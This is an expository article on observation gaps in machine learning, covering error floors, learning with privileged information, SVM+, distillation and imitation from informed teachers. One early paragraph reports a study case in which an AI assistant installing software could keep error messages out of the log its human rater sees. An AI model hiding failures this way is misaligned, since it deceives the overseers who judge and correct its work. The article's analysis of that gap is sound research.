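# Closing observation gaps by giving evaluators or learners more information

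## What an observation gap is and who can have one

A machine learning system, or learner, gets its behaviour from examples and feedback instead of hand-written rules, then acts on the inputs it receives, such as a scan, a patient's record or the text of a request. During training, and often afterwards, an evaluator, which may be a person or a second model, checks the learner's answers and supplies the labels, ratings or verdicts that guide it. Both can go wrong, however skilled they are, when the right answer depends on a fact that neither has seen. A larger model cannot infer that fact from inputs that contain no trace of it, and more examples with the same omission do not supply it. Information from outside can help, whether it comes from extra measurements during training, better tools for the evaluator, a view of the model's internal workings, or more sensors.

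Three terms make the problem exact. The state is everything about a situation that could bear on the right answer. An observation is the part of the state that a given party sees. The target is the answer or behaviour that is really wanted, as a function of the state. Write O(s) for what a party observes in state s and T(s) for the target. The party has an observation gap if there are two states s and s′ with

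O(s) = O(s′) but T(s) ≠ T(s′).

Any rule based only on O treats the two states alike, so it cannot be reliably right in both. O differs between parties, so one party can have a gap where another has none.

In one example from emergency medicine, the learner is the one missing information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, whom doctors had to admit or send home. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine inputs. Sorting the patients by those inputs gave 669 groups, and an algorithm that uses only those inputs cannot distinguish between patients in the same group. The doctors' decisions still tended to track which patients in a group suffered an adverse event. Doctors can examine the patient, and the nine inputs omit most of what an examination can show. Most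 groups held only a handful of people, though, so the evidence is only suggestive. The pattern was clearer when the researchers grouped patients by the score itself, but that result has a different weakness, since a better formula using the same nine inputs might recover some of what the score misses.

The evaluator can instead be the one who lacks information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and sees the whole process, while the person rating its work sees only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log, so a log without errors could mean either that the assistant left the system untouched or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message.

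Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, tested an evaluator of this kind in a small experiment. A coding agent wrote scripts that built a 3D scene of a house with trees and cars, and one person commented on the rendered picture without seeing the code. The state includes the code, the observation is the picture, and the target is the correction the code needs. In one sequence of runs, the program counted the ground as an obstacle, so every placement collided with something, the script ran out of time, and the trees and cars never appeared. The person reported missing objects. The agent reworked its placement code and dropped the house from the collision checks, which made objects overlap. When the person reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the checks, including the ground, and the first failure returned. At each of three levels of instruction detail, none of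 ten runs produced a fully correct scene. Wang and Wang then added a constraint to the task to leave the ground out of collision checks, and all three new tests succeeded within three cycles. However, they gave this information to the agent, not the evaluator. The experiment therefore shows what information was missing, but not whether a person who could see the code would have found it.

### The error floor

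The cost of a gap depends on how often look-alike states differ in their targets. Take a target with two values, yes and no, and let p(x) be the probability of yes among all cases with observation x. Answering yes at x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and answering no is wrong with probability p(x). The best rule takes the smaller risk at every x, and its average error is the error floor:

floor = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))],

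where E is the average over observations, each weighted by how often it occurs. Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. As Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define it, the minimum runs over all measurable functions, which in practice means every rule anyone could write down or train. No choice of architecture gets below it.

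Suppose a clinic wants to tell from a scan whether a growth is malignant. Half of all scans show a shadow, and the scan holds nothing else of use. Of the patients with a shadow, 70% have a malignant growth; of those with a clear scan, 10% do. The best rule calls every shadow malignant and every clear scan benign, and its error is

0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 20%.

Among 1,000 patients, this produces 150 false alarms and 50 missed cancers, an error rate of 20%. A model a thousand times larger would do no better, because the 350 patients with a malignant growth behind the shadow and the 150 with a benign one give it the same input. Without the scan, the lowest possible error rate would be 40%, the share of growths that are malignant, so the scan halves it. A decisive biopsy result reduces it to zero if the model has that result when it answers.

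The 20% floor weights false alarms and missed cancers equally. Other measures have their own floors. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives one for the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rate among the ill and the error rate among the healthy. For the clinic, the same observation gap gives a balanced error floor of (50/400 + 150/600)/2, or 18.75%.

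For an ideal predictor, a further observation z can never raise the floor. The proof takes two lines:

- A predictor that receives both x and z can ignore z and use the best rule for x.
- The lowest error over all rules for (x, z) is therefore no higher than the lowest over all rules for x.

In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky (2020) prove a more general version that holds for any way of scoring errors. The guarantee covers only ideal predictors, so a learner with limited data can do worse when given more inputs.

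The proof also does not guarantee that an added observation lowers the floor. The floor drops only if the observation changes the best answer for somebody. For example, a blood test might split the patients with a shadow into two equal groups, one with 80% malignant growths and one with 60%. The test is informative, but the best answer is still "malignant" in both groups, so the error among these patients is still 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 30%.

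A quantity computed from x cannot separate cases that share the same x. Sharpening a scan in software or drawing it in colour may make a shadow easier to find, but it cannot separate two patients whose scans were identical. *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations* (2020) likewise points out that transforming the inputs can discard distinctions and so raise the lowest achievable error, but can never lower it.

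### Four faults that resemble a gap

A clinic with a dozen past scans might, by bad luck, find that three of its four clear scans came from patients with cancer, and conclude that clear scans mean cancer. Its error rate would then be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 60%. The clinic has too little data, so more scans of the same kind would bring the error down towards 20%, but no lower.

If more data does not help, the cause is not necessarily an observation gap. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. All training examples come from one region of inputs, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, one hidden bit determines every label. A million examples from the first region teach the learner nothing about the second, but a single example from the second reveals the bit. The clinic would have the same problem if all its past scans came from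 adults and it began to scan children. The learner can see each patient's age but has no examples of children, so scans of children would help and more scans of adults would not.

The class of models can also be too narrow. If a model must give every patient the same verdict, its best choice is "benign", and it errs on 40% however many scans it trains on. A model free to answer differently for shadows and clear scans reaches 20%. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) gives the standard split of a model's error above the floor:

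error − floor = (error − best in class) + (best in class − floor).

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from limited data, and the second is the approximation error, which comes from the narrow class. An observation gap appears in neither because it raises the floor, which is the lowest error possible with the available information.

In practice nobody knows the floor, and in all of these cases training converges and the learning curve flattens. *Is the learner or the summary the limit?* (Ashiya and Malik, 2026) shows one way to tell the cases apart, using cosmic rays. Physicists infer a cosmic ray's energy from the shower of particles it sets off in the atmosphere, but archives often keep only a few fitted numbers per shower. To estimate the floor without training any predictor, Ashiya and Malik paired simulated showers with nearly identical archived numbers and measured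 how much their true energies differed. For all but the highest energies, a standard model came within 2.2% of the estimated floor, so a larger one had almost nothing left to gain. Replacing the fitted particle counts with the true ones, which only a simulation provides, removed 70 to 72% of the error variance at the lowest energies. For a second detector, images drawn from the fitted numbers did no better than the numbers themselves. On test problems with known floors, the method was accurate to 1.9% with eight input quantities but failed with 32, so it suits short lists of measurements and not whole images.

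A third fault occurs when an evaluator has the evidence but cannot judge it, like a trainee who has the biopsy slide but cannot read it. The evaluator lacks competence if a perfect judge with the same evidence would make none of the errors, and lacks information if some errors would remain. Research on debate, in which AI models argue before a weaker judge, has to distinguish these two problems, because a method that helps a judge who cannot follow an argument may do little for one who never received the relevant document. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge has the problem and the proposed answer, and the difficulty is verifying that answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that the judge and debaters in experiments should ideally differ in several abilities, and not only in the information they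 have.

Mixing up the two can distort an estimate of the floor. One way to estimate p(x) is to ask many people about the same case and take the share who say yes. Ushio and colleagues (2025) report that this method put the floor above the error of an existing image model on a well-known set of 10,000 small images with roughly 50 human labels each. Since no model can beat the true floor, much of the disagreement must have come from people's trouble with tiny pictures rather than from a lack of information in the pictures.

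The last fault is asking the wrong question. "Does this scan show a shadow?" and "Is this growth malignant?" have different targets. A model that finds every shadow makes no errors on the first question but has a 20% error rate on the second, and a biopsy is irrelevant to the first. Someone has to decide which question the clinic wants answered. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from the image alone, and separately labelled the matching written reports without the images. Switching label sets changed which model ranked best, and for some conditions the best model under one set failed under the other. The reports reflect clinical context that the image lacks, so a model that reads only images but has to match labels taken from the reports may also have an observation gap.

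### Where information can enter

New information can go to the learner or the evaluator, during training or during use. The clinic could use its biopsies in any of these four ways, with quite different results.

If the learner receives the biopsy result during use, its floor drops from 20% to zero. Biopsying only the patients with a shadow would lower it to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, with half as many biopsies. The result has to exist when the learner answers, which is easy to get wrong with medical records. Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design*, points out that the reason for a chest X-ray is usually on file before anyone reads the image, while the report is written afterwards. A model that scores well when given the report may only be repeating what a radiologist already wrote.

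Biopsy data available to the learner only during training doesn't lower the 20% floor, because the finished model still works from the scan alone. It may help the model reach that floor with fewer examples. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* that such information changes how the predictor "is learned, but not what information" it may use later.

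An evaluator who labels the training scans without biopsies will mark every shadow malignant and every clear scan benign. A learner that copies these labels will give its verdicts with certainty, and a test against the same labels will show no errors. If the evaluator had biopsy results, the learner could learn from the labels that 70% of shadows and 10% of clear scans are malignant. Its verdicts would stay the same and would still be wrong for 20% of patients, but the clinic would know that error rate and could see which patients most need a biopsy. If only 40% of shadows were malignant, the better labels would also change the verdict on shadows.

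When the model is in use, an evaluator with the biopsy result can catch all 200 errors per 1,000 patients before they do harm, although this doesn't make the model more accurate. Like the model, a second reader who has only the same scan will be wrong at least 20% of the time, and combining their judgments doesn't lower that limit.

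## Extra information for the learner during training only

Records of past cases often contain facts that won't be available when a new case arrives. For example, a hospital may want to predict, before an operation, how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. For earlier patients, it also has notes on complications during surgery and symptoms in the first weeks of recovery. Vashist and Vapnik (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, proposed learning using privileged information, a way to train a model on such facts even though they won't be available when the model is used.

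An ordinary training example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. Here a teacher adds extra information x*, so the learner trains on triplets (x, x*, y). The goal is still a rule that predicts y from x alone. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the surgery example and also describes a classifier of biopsy images that trains with pathologists' written reports. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) lists further cases from the original work. For proteins, x is the amino-acid sequence and x* is the three-dimensional structure, which is slow and difficult to determine. For tiny images of the digits 5 and 8, an expert wrote poetic descriptions, which became 21 scores for qualities such as tilt, stability and aggressiveness.

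### SVM+ and the hard examples

Vashist and Vapnik built their method, SVM+, on the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM sorts examples into two classes, coded y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x + b, where the weights w and the number b define a flat boundary. It looks for a boundary with a wide margin, meaning a broad empty strip on either side. If the classes overlap, no boundary gets every example right, so the SVM gives each example i a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which that example may violate the margin. An example with zero slack lies on the correct side and outside the strip. One with slack above 1 lies on the wrong side of the boundary. Training minimizes

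½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin, and C sets the price of slack.

With m inputs and n examples, the learner has to estimate m + 1 numbers for the boundary and n slacks. It always has more unknowns than examples, however much data it collects, and Vapnik and Izmailov suspect that this is why learning is slow when classes overlap. An oracle that supplied the slacks would leave only the m + 1 numbers that matter. SVM+ uses x* as a stand-in for the oracle. It models each slack as

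ξᵢ = w*·xᵢ* + b*,

so that a few shared numbers, w* and b*, determine all n slacks. It then fits the boundary and the slack model together, by minimizing

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C·Σ(w*·xᵢ* + b*)

under the same constraints, with the modelled slack in place of ξᵢ. The constant γ limits how elaborate the slack model can become. After training, w* and b* have no further use.

*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, 2014) illustrates the effect with two training examples. If the slack model gives the first a slack of 10 and the second a slack of 0, the constraint for the first becomes y₁(w·x₁ + b) ≥ −9, which almost any boundary satisfies, while the constraint for the second remains y₂(w·x₂ + b) ≥ 1. The learner therefore almost entirely ignores the first example, which is hard, and fits the second, which is easy.

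In the clinic that classifies growths from scans, a bare biopsy result would be useless as x* because it only repeats the label. A pathologist's note that a tumour was too small to show on the scan would be more helpful. In the earlier example, the clinic had a dozen scans, and three misleading ones led it to a rule with a 60% error rate. If such notes mark every misleading scan, SVM+ can give those cases large slack and fit the rest, where every shadow is malignant and every clear scan is benign. It can then find the best rule, which has a 20% error rate, from the same dozen patients.

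### How much faster learning could be

The theoretical case for SVM+ rests on bounds for the estimation error, or excess error over the best rule in the learner's class. The bounds depend on the number of training examples n and the class's VC dimension h, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the class fits all the training data, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to h/n. Otherwise, it shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to √(h/n).

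Setting h and other constants aside, an excess error of 0.01 requires

- 1/√n = 0.01, or n = 10,000 examples, at the slow rate;
- 1/n = 0.01, or n = 100 examples, at the fast rate.

For an excess error of 0.001 the figures are a million and a thousand.

Vapnik and Izmailov state two results, which they credit to the 2009 paper, on when the fast rate applies to overlapping classes. In the first, the learner receives the exact slacks of the best rule in its class, and its excess error shrinks as h/n. But no real teacher knows those slacks. In the second, the learner has to estimate a model of the slacks, which has its own VC dimension h*. One part of this bound shrinks quickly, as (h + h*)/n. The other part depends on how fast the slack model improves, which in standard situations is only √(h*/n).

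The slow rate therefore returns unless the teacher chooses x* so well that slacks are unusually easy to learn from it. Vapnik and Izmailov describe rates between the two extremes for such cases and conjecture that a skilled teacher can achieve them. At a rate of n^(−3/4), for instance, an excess error of 0.01 would take about 460 examples. A simple slack model can help even at the slow rate. With h = 100 and h* = 5, the dominant term falls to 0.01 after about 50,000 examples instead of a million. This reduces the number of examples by a constant factor, but it doesn't provide the faster rate that made the proposal attractive.

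### Generalized distillation

SVM+ ties the idea to one family of models. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, proposed a version for any kind of learner, which they call generalized distillation:

1. Train a teacher model to predict y from x*.
2. Have the teacher give each training example a soft label s, such as "80% malignant", in place of a plain yes or no. A setting called the temperature controls how far to pull these probabilities towards each other.
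3. Train a student model, which sees only x, to minimize (1 − λ)·loss(y, student(x)) + λ·loss(s, student(x)). At λ = 0 the student ignores the teacher, and at λ = 1 it only imitates.

In ordinary distillation, a large model trains a smaller one on the same inputs. Here the teacher can be the simpler model, because its inputs suit the task better. A pathologist's vocabulary mostly describes tissue, while pixels can also depict buildings and animals, so a simple rule over the reports may perform as well as a complicated rule over pixels.

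Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain the benefit by adding two errors, the teacher's error relative to the truth and the student's error relative to the teacher. They assume the first shrinks at the fast rate, 1/n, and the second at a rate n^(−α), with α between ½ and 1. If α exceeds ½ and the teacher's class is small and accurate, the sum can be lower than the error of a student learning alone. They do not prove that α exceeds ½. They argue that it usually should, since the teacher's probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no labels, and they expect the largest benefit when data is scarce.

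The blood test splits patients with a shadow into two equal groups, in which 80% and 60% of growths are malignant. A student that is given only the shadow has to learn the average, 70%. Estimating this average with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 patients with yes-or-no labels, but only four with soft labels of 0.8 and 0.6, because the soft labels vary much less. However, the teacher must already have those two figures. If it estimates them by counting malignant growths among the same patients, its soft labels have the same average as the yes-or-no labels, and the student gains nothing. The teacher has to use something more, such as a simple formula that makes better use of few cases, or blood tests from patients without a diagnosis.

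### Why the error floor stays in place

A faster route to the best rule does not make that rule any better. The argument needs three premises:

1. In use, the model receives x and not x*, so its answer is a function of x, apart from any randomness of its own.
2. Training with x* can change which function of x the learner ends up with, but it adds nothing to the inputs that the function later receives.
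3. The error floor is the lowest error of any function of x, however the learner arrived at it.

So no method of training with x* can bring the error below the floor. Randomizing among rules doesn't help, because the error of a random mixture is an average of the rules' errors.

The scan example is small enough to check completely. The input is either a shadow or a clear scan, so only four fixed rules exist:

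| Verdict on a shadow | Verdict on a clear scan | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| malignant | benign | 20% |
| benign | benign | 40% |
| malignant | malignant | 60% |
| benign | malignant | 80% |

Biopsies, pathologists' notes and soft labels can all help the learner choose the first row. They cannot add a fifth.

A model trained to reconstruct x* from x and then use the reconstruction still cannot separate patients with identical scans, because the reconstruction is computed from x.

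How much the learner loses when x* is removed depends on where x* came from. Vapnik and Izmailov remark that a rule based on pathologists' reports cannot beat the best possible rule based on the images, because all the information in the reports originates in the images. This holds if the pathologist looked at nothing else, but not in their surgery example, because complications during an operation provide information about the outcome that no earlier record contains. In that case, the teacher's lowest achievable error can be below the student's. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) gives a measure of this difference for agents that learn by trial and error. The measure, which common training methods never compute, is zero exactly when the privileged signal adds nothing to what the agent's situation and action already reveal about the target.

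At the other extreme, x* can be computed entirely from x. In *Machine learning with minimal use of quantum computers* (2026), a quantum computer calculates extra features of each training input, which the finished model doesn't receive. These features add no information beyond x, so any advantage they give is computational. Such an advantage doesn't conflict with the argument, because the definition of the floor allows unlimited computation.

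### The dispute over whether it works

Early experiments on small datasets were encouraging. Sharmanska and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of animals apart, using 100 images per animal and a list of attributes such as colour and habitat as x*. SVM+ beat a plain SVM on 27 of 45 pairs, and their own variant beat the plain SVM on 32, but the gains were always under two percentage points. With boxes around the objects as x*, accuracy at recognizing rugby balls rose from 76.1% to 82.9%. A classifier trained and tested only on the contents of the boxes reached 71.1%, so the improvement did not come from copying a better classifier.

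Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, doubt that such gains generally come from x*. They object that the theory assumes much of what it needs to show. The conditions for the fast rate of SVM+ apply only to a restricted family of rules, and generalized distillation assumes a fast rate of learning from the teacher.

They also reran the original distillation experiments. In one simulation, x had 50 components and x* gave each example's exact position relative to the true boundary, before random noise affected the label. With 200 training examples, the distilled student reached 95% accuracy, while a student without a teacher reached 87%. The student without a teacher rose to 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, while the distilled student stayed at 95%. As the floor argument predicts, x* reduced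 the number of examples the student needed but did not raise the accuracy it eventually reached. However, few real teachers could supply such an informative x*.

In another of the original experiments, the teacher saw handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels and the student saw them at 7 by 7. Distillation was ahead after 50 passes through the data, when the original experiment stopped, but the lead disappeared when Provodin and colleagues trained all the models longer. They found a different problem with TRAM, a method in which two output branches share the early layers of a network and only one branch receives x*. In a test where 30% of labels were random and x* identified which ones, TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network. It learned just as fast when the researchers replaced x* with zeros, so the improvement came from the network's design.

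Finally, they tried both methods on four real datasets. The first two rows below give a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the last two give accuracy in percent.

| Task | No x* | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher that keeps x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat purchases | 63.13 | 62.88 | 62.89 | 73.23 |
| Heart disease | 61.64 | 61.11 | 61.62 | 67.38 |
| Hazardous asteroids | 90.28 | 90.29 | 90.26 | 91.35 |
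| Smoking and drinking | 69.05 | 69.09 | 66.54 | 73.08 |

The teacher did better in every row, which confirms that x* was informative, but neither method improved noticeably on a model that never had x*. The figures don't show whether the students missed something they could have learned or were already close to the lowest error achievable with x alone. The second explanation is plausible because the last three datasets have between about 90,000 and 900,000 records, and even the optimistic theory predicts little benefit at that size. The results are therefore good evidence against expecting a benefit on large datasets, but much weaker evidence about small ones. Provodin and colleagues say they have not ruled out a real transfer of knowledge.

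Even where knowing which examples are hard helps, x* may not be the only way to find them. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, gave each training example its own weight in an ordinary SVM. With a large validation set to learn the weights from, they outperformed SVM+ on handwritten digits without any privileged features.

Theory also limits how rich x* can usefully be. *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information* (Pechyony and Vapnik, 2010) extended the approach beyond SVMs with privileged empirical risk minimization. In a simple form, the learner picks two rules together. One predicts y from x, and the other uses x* to decide which training examples to ignore. The learner minimizes the number of examples that it either misclassifies or ignores, so ignoring a misclassified example does not lower the total.

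Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found a mistake in the theory of this method. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the VC dimension of the combined class of rules is the sum of the VC dimensions of the two classes. Sharoni and Sabato constructed two classes of dimension 1 whose combination has dimension 3. With corrected bounds, they showed that the method can have a better worst-case guarantee than ordinary training only if h* is at most about 2.25h. The rule for ignoring examples has to be learned from the same data, and a very flexible rule can ignore almost any example the learner gets wrong.

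The limit excludes some natural uses. A linear rule on 7-by-7-pixel images has a VC dimension of 50, and one on 28-by-28 images has 785, far above the permitted 112 or so. Sharoni and Sabato note that their result concerns worst cases and a loss that counts errors. With the smoother losses that practical systems minimize, x* might still make a good rule easier to find.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026). It studies models that train on huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. Since a program generates each artificial table, its hidden parameters are available as x*. In a first trial on spotting outliers, models with this information learned faster and reached a lower final loss. Some of them also received it during testing, so their results are weak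 evidence about training-only information. But one variant had to reconstruct the parameters from the table itself and did about as well as a model that was given them. The table must therefore have contained most of what was needed, and the ordinary model had not learned to extract it. The final loss could fall because the ordinary model's loss was still above its floor.

### What deployment can realize

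Bokov and colleagues separate how much x* could help from how much of that help remains once x* is removed. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a weighted collection of predictors by their training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows as the weights move away from a prior, which is a weighting fixed before seeing any data.

The potential of the extra information x* is the difference in error between two idealized learners, one that never has x* and one that has it both in training and in use. A realistic learner trains with x* and then needs a deployment map, a fixed procedure that turns a function of x and x* into a function of x alone. The map might average the predictions over the values of x* that are likely for a given x. The realization is what this learner gains over the one that never had x*.

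Suppose that in the clinic, x* includes both the biopsy result and the pathologist's note. With unlimited data, the potential of x* is the full 20% error floor, and its realization is zero. With only the dozen scans that gave the clinic a 60% error rate, the potential is 60 percentage points, but deployment can realize at most 40 of them because the 20% floor remains.

To estimate the potential before fitting either learner, Bokov and colleagues average exp(−λr) over the prior, where r is a predictor's training error and λ sets how heavily errors count. The average is high if many of the predictors fit the data well. ΔZ is the logarithm of this average with x* minus its logarithm without x*. If ΔZ is positive, the learner that keeps x* has the better error bound. The deployed learner has a better bound than one that never had x* if ΔZ exceeds λD, where D is the rise in training error when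 the deployment map removes x*. A better bound does not guarantee a lower error, and Bokov and colleagues give stricter conditions that do.

They tested ΔZ in two small simulations. In the first, the learner had eight points from two overlapping clusters, and x* identified each point's cluster. Across different degrees of overlap, ΔZ correlated with the actual gain on new data at 0.911. In the second, the learner had 50 points with unreliable labels near a circular boundary, and x* was a noisy measure of distance from the boundary. ΔZ and the gain in accuracy both shrank as they added noise to x*.

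Both simulations used losses without an upper limit, to which the bounds do not strictly apply, so ΔZ served only as a diagnostic. The deployment map also left the model's parameters unchanged in both simulations, so they tested the measure of potential where deployment was easy. How to design a map that preserves the gain in harder cases remains an open problem.

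## Teachers who see what the learner cannot

So far the learner has only had to give a verdict. Robots, driving systems and software agents also choose actions, and some actions, such as turning a camera or opening a file, are useful mainly because they reveal information. A teacher who already has that information never needs to take them, so a learner that copies this teacher never sees them and can do far worse than its own observations would allow.

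Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors, each equally likely to be the right one. The right door gives a reward of 10, and the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. Listening reveals the right door but carries a penalty of 1. The teacher already knows which door is right, so it never listens.

| Policy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The teacher opens the door it knows to be right | 10 |
| The best learner listens, then opens the right door | 10 − 1 = 9 |
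| A copy of the teacher opens a door without listening | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 |

The copy earns 54 less than a learner with the same observations could earn. This loss is the imitation gap, although Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, use the term for the mismatch in behaviour that causes it. The best learner still earns 1 less than the teacher because it does not know the door, and no training method can remove that difference.

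Weihs and colleagues prove that a copy averages the teacher's actions over the facts it cannot see. Take all the states that look the same to the learner, and let p(a) be the share of them in which the teacher takes action a. The learner gives each action a probability q(a), and the usual training objective minimizes

−Σ p(a) log q(a).

The minimum is at q = p. Before anyone listens, the teacher opens the left door in half of the cases and the right door in the other half, so the copy opens each with probability ½ and listens with probability 0. More demonstrations would not change these probabilities. The teacher also never opens the wrong door, so the copy cannot learn from the demonstrations that doing so carries a penalty of 100. A learner that output a steering angle and minimized squared error would average the two angles and drive into the wall between the doors.

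In another of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor. Each end is ten steps from the start, and the learner can see only one step ahead. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it. A learner that imitates the teacher steps left or right at random until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. A learner that walks toward one end, and turns back if the goal is not there, needs an average of 19. In a two-dimensional version of this task, Weihs and colleagues found that learners acquired better policies from teachers whose field of view was closer to their own.

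Further training with rewards does not always undo the damage done by copying the teacher. In the Poisoned Doors task, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which the learner can find only by trial and error. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the teacher always opens the one that gives 2. A learner that copies the teacher cannot tell which door that is, so with four doors it picks at random among the three without a code and averages −2/3. To do better, it has to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance, so it is worse off than a learner that starts from scratch.

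Asking the teacher for more advice does not help either. In a standard method called DAgger, the learner acts and the teacher labels each situation the learner reaches. If the robot happens to listen, the teacher's next label is useful because it names the door the robot has just identified. But the teacher's first label is still "open this door", never "listen". *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) reports that DAgger was generally worse than plain copying at learning to explore when the goal was hidden, because the same path received labels pointing towards different goals.

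### When copying is safe

Copying causes little harm if the learner can recover what the teacher saw. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) gives the example of a driving system called Learning by Cheating. One model learns to drive given the exact layout of the scene, and a second learns to imitate it from camera images. The images show most of what the layout contains, so the second model has little missing information to average over.

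Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, prove that copying an informed expert is efficient when, roughly, the learner's past observations and actions determine the hidden state. They also show that copying can fail when observations are merely informative about the state.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) study the cases in between. They measure the learner's uncertainty about the state as one minus the probability of the most likely state, given everything the learner has observed. For the two doors this is 0.5 before listening and 0 afterwards. If it stays small throughout a task, a copy cannot do much worse than its teacher. In simulations of a walker, a dog and a humanoid, copying did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error,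 as long as the motors were reliable. Copying became less competitive as the researchers added random noise to the movements. Training the expert with extra noise made it a better teacher, even though the student would not face that extra noise.

### Repairs from robotics and reinforcement learning

One solution is to give the extra information to a critic but not to the actor. The actor chooses actions using only the learner's own observations. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates. The critic can use the full state because it is needed only during training. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), a learner trained to imitate a fully informed expert improved faster at first, but its performance levelled off below that of an actor trained with such a critic.

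The critic must also receive the learner's history. *Informed POMDP* (2023) and Cai and colleagues both cite earlier proofs that a critic which sees only the state gives the actor biased guidance. The two-door example shows why. A critic that sees only which door is right must give the same estimate before and after the robot listens. If the robot still guesses nearly every time, that estimate is about −45. A common way to score an action is to add its immediate payoff to the estimate for the situation that follows, so listening scores −1 − 45 = −46, which is worse than guessing. A critic that also sees whether the robot has listened can learn that the next situation is worth 10, provided the robot then acts on what it heard. Listening then scores −1 + 10 = 9.

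This method suits tasks where gathering information matters and the designers can measure success. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses it to teach robots to look for what they need. Extra sensors inform value estimates during training, while the robot acts on its own history. The learner must still try gathering information occasionally so that the critic has attempts to evaluate.

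A second repair keeps the informed teacher but corrects it with the learner's own reward. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, trains an auxiliary model to predict the teacher's action from the learner's observations. Where the prediction succeeds, the learner imitates. Where it fails, the learner relies on reward. With w for the weight on imitation, which lies between 0 and 1, the loss in each state is

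w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reward-based loss).

Before the robot listens, the auxiliary model can only give each door a probability of ½, so w is low and the robot learns from its payoffs. After it listens, the prediction is certain and the robot can copy the teacher. Across thirteen tasks, ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, reward alone and fixed combinations of the two. It works best when the teacher is a good guide most of the time and the learner can learn from a reward when the teacher is not.

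Another option is to change the teacher so that it demonstrates listening, even though it doesn't need to listen. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that this requires a teacher that can be retrained along with the student, which rules out a fixed expert or a set of recordings.

The learner can also infer the hidden fact from its own history. Robert and Qader cite RMA, a method for walking robots, in which the student learns to reconstruct the privileged information from what it has recently sensed and done. A robot on ice, for example, can tell from its last few steps that the ground is slippery. This works when ordinary behaviour leaves traces of the hidden fact. In the two-door example, the robot finds no trace until it listens, so it also needs a reason to explore. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) provides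 this reason by combining the expert's demonstrations with prior assumptions about rewards. The prior can include the penalty for opening the wrong door, which no expert demonstrates, but the method also needs a simulator, and its exploration depends on how good the prior is.

### Language models that teach themselves

A language model can play both teacher and student, because text added to its input changes how it answers. In on-policy self-distillation, training on a mathematics problem proceeds as follows:

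1. The student sees the problem x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen copy of the same model, sees the problem and a worked solution z. It writes nothing. At each position of the student's answer, it gives its probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of one.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, by minimizing the average over positions n of D(teacher(· | x, z, y before n) ‖ student(· | x, y before n)), where D measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities.

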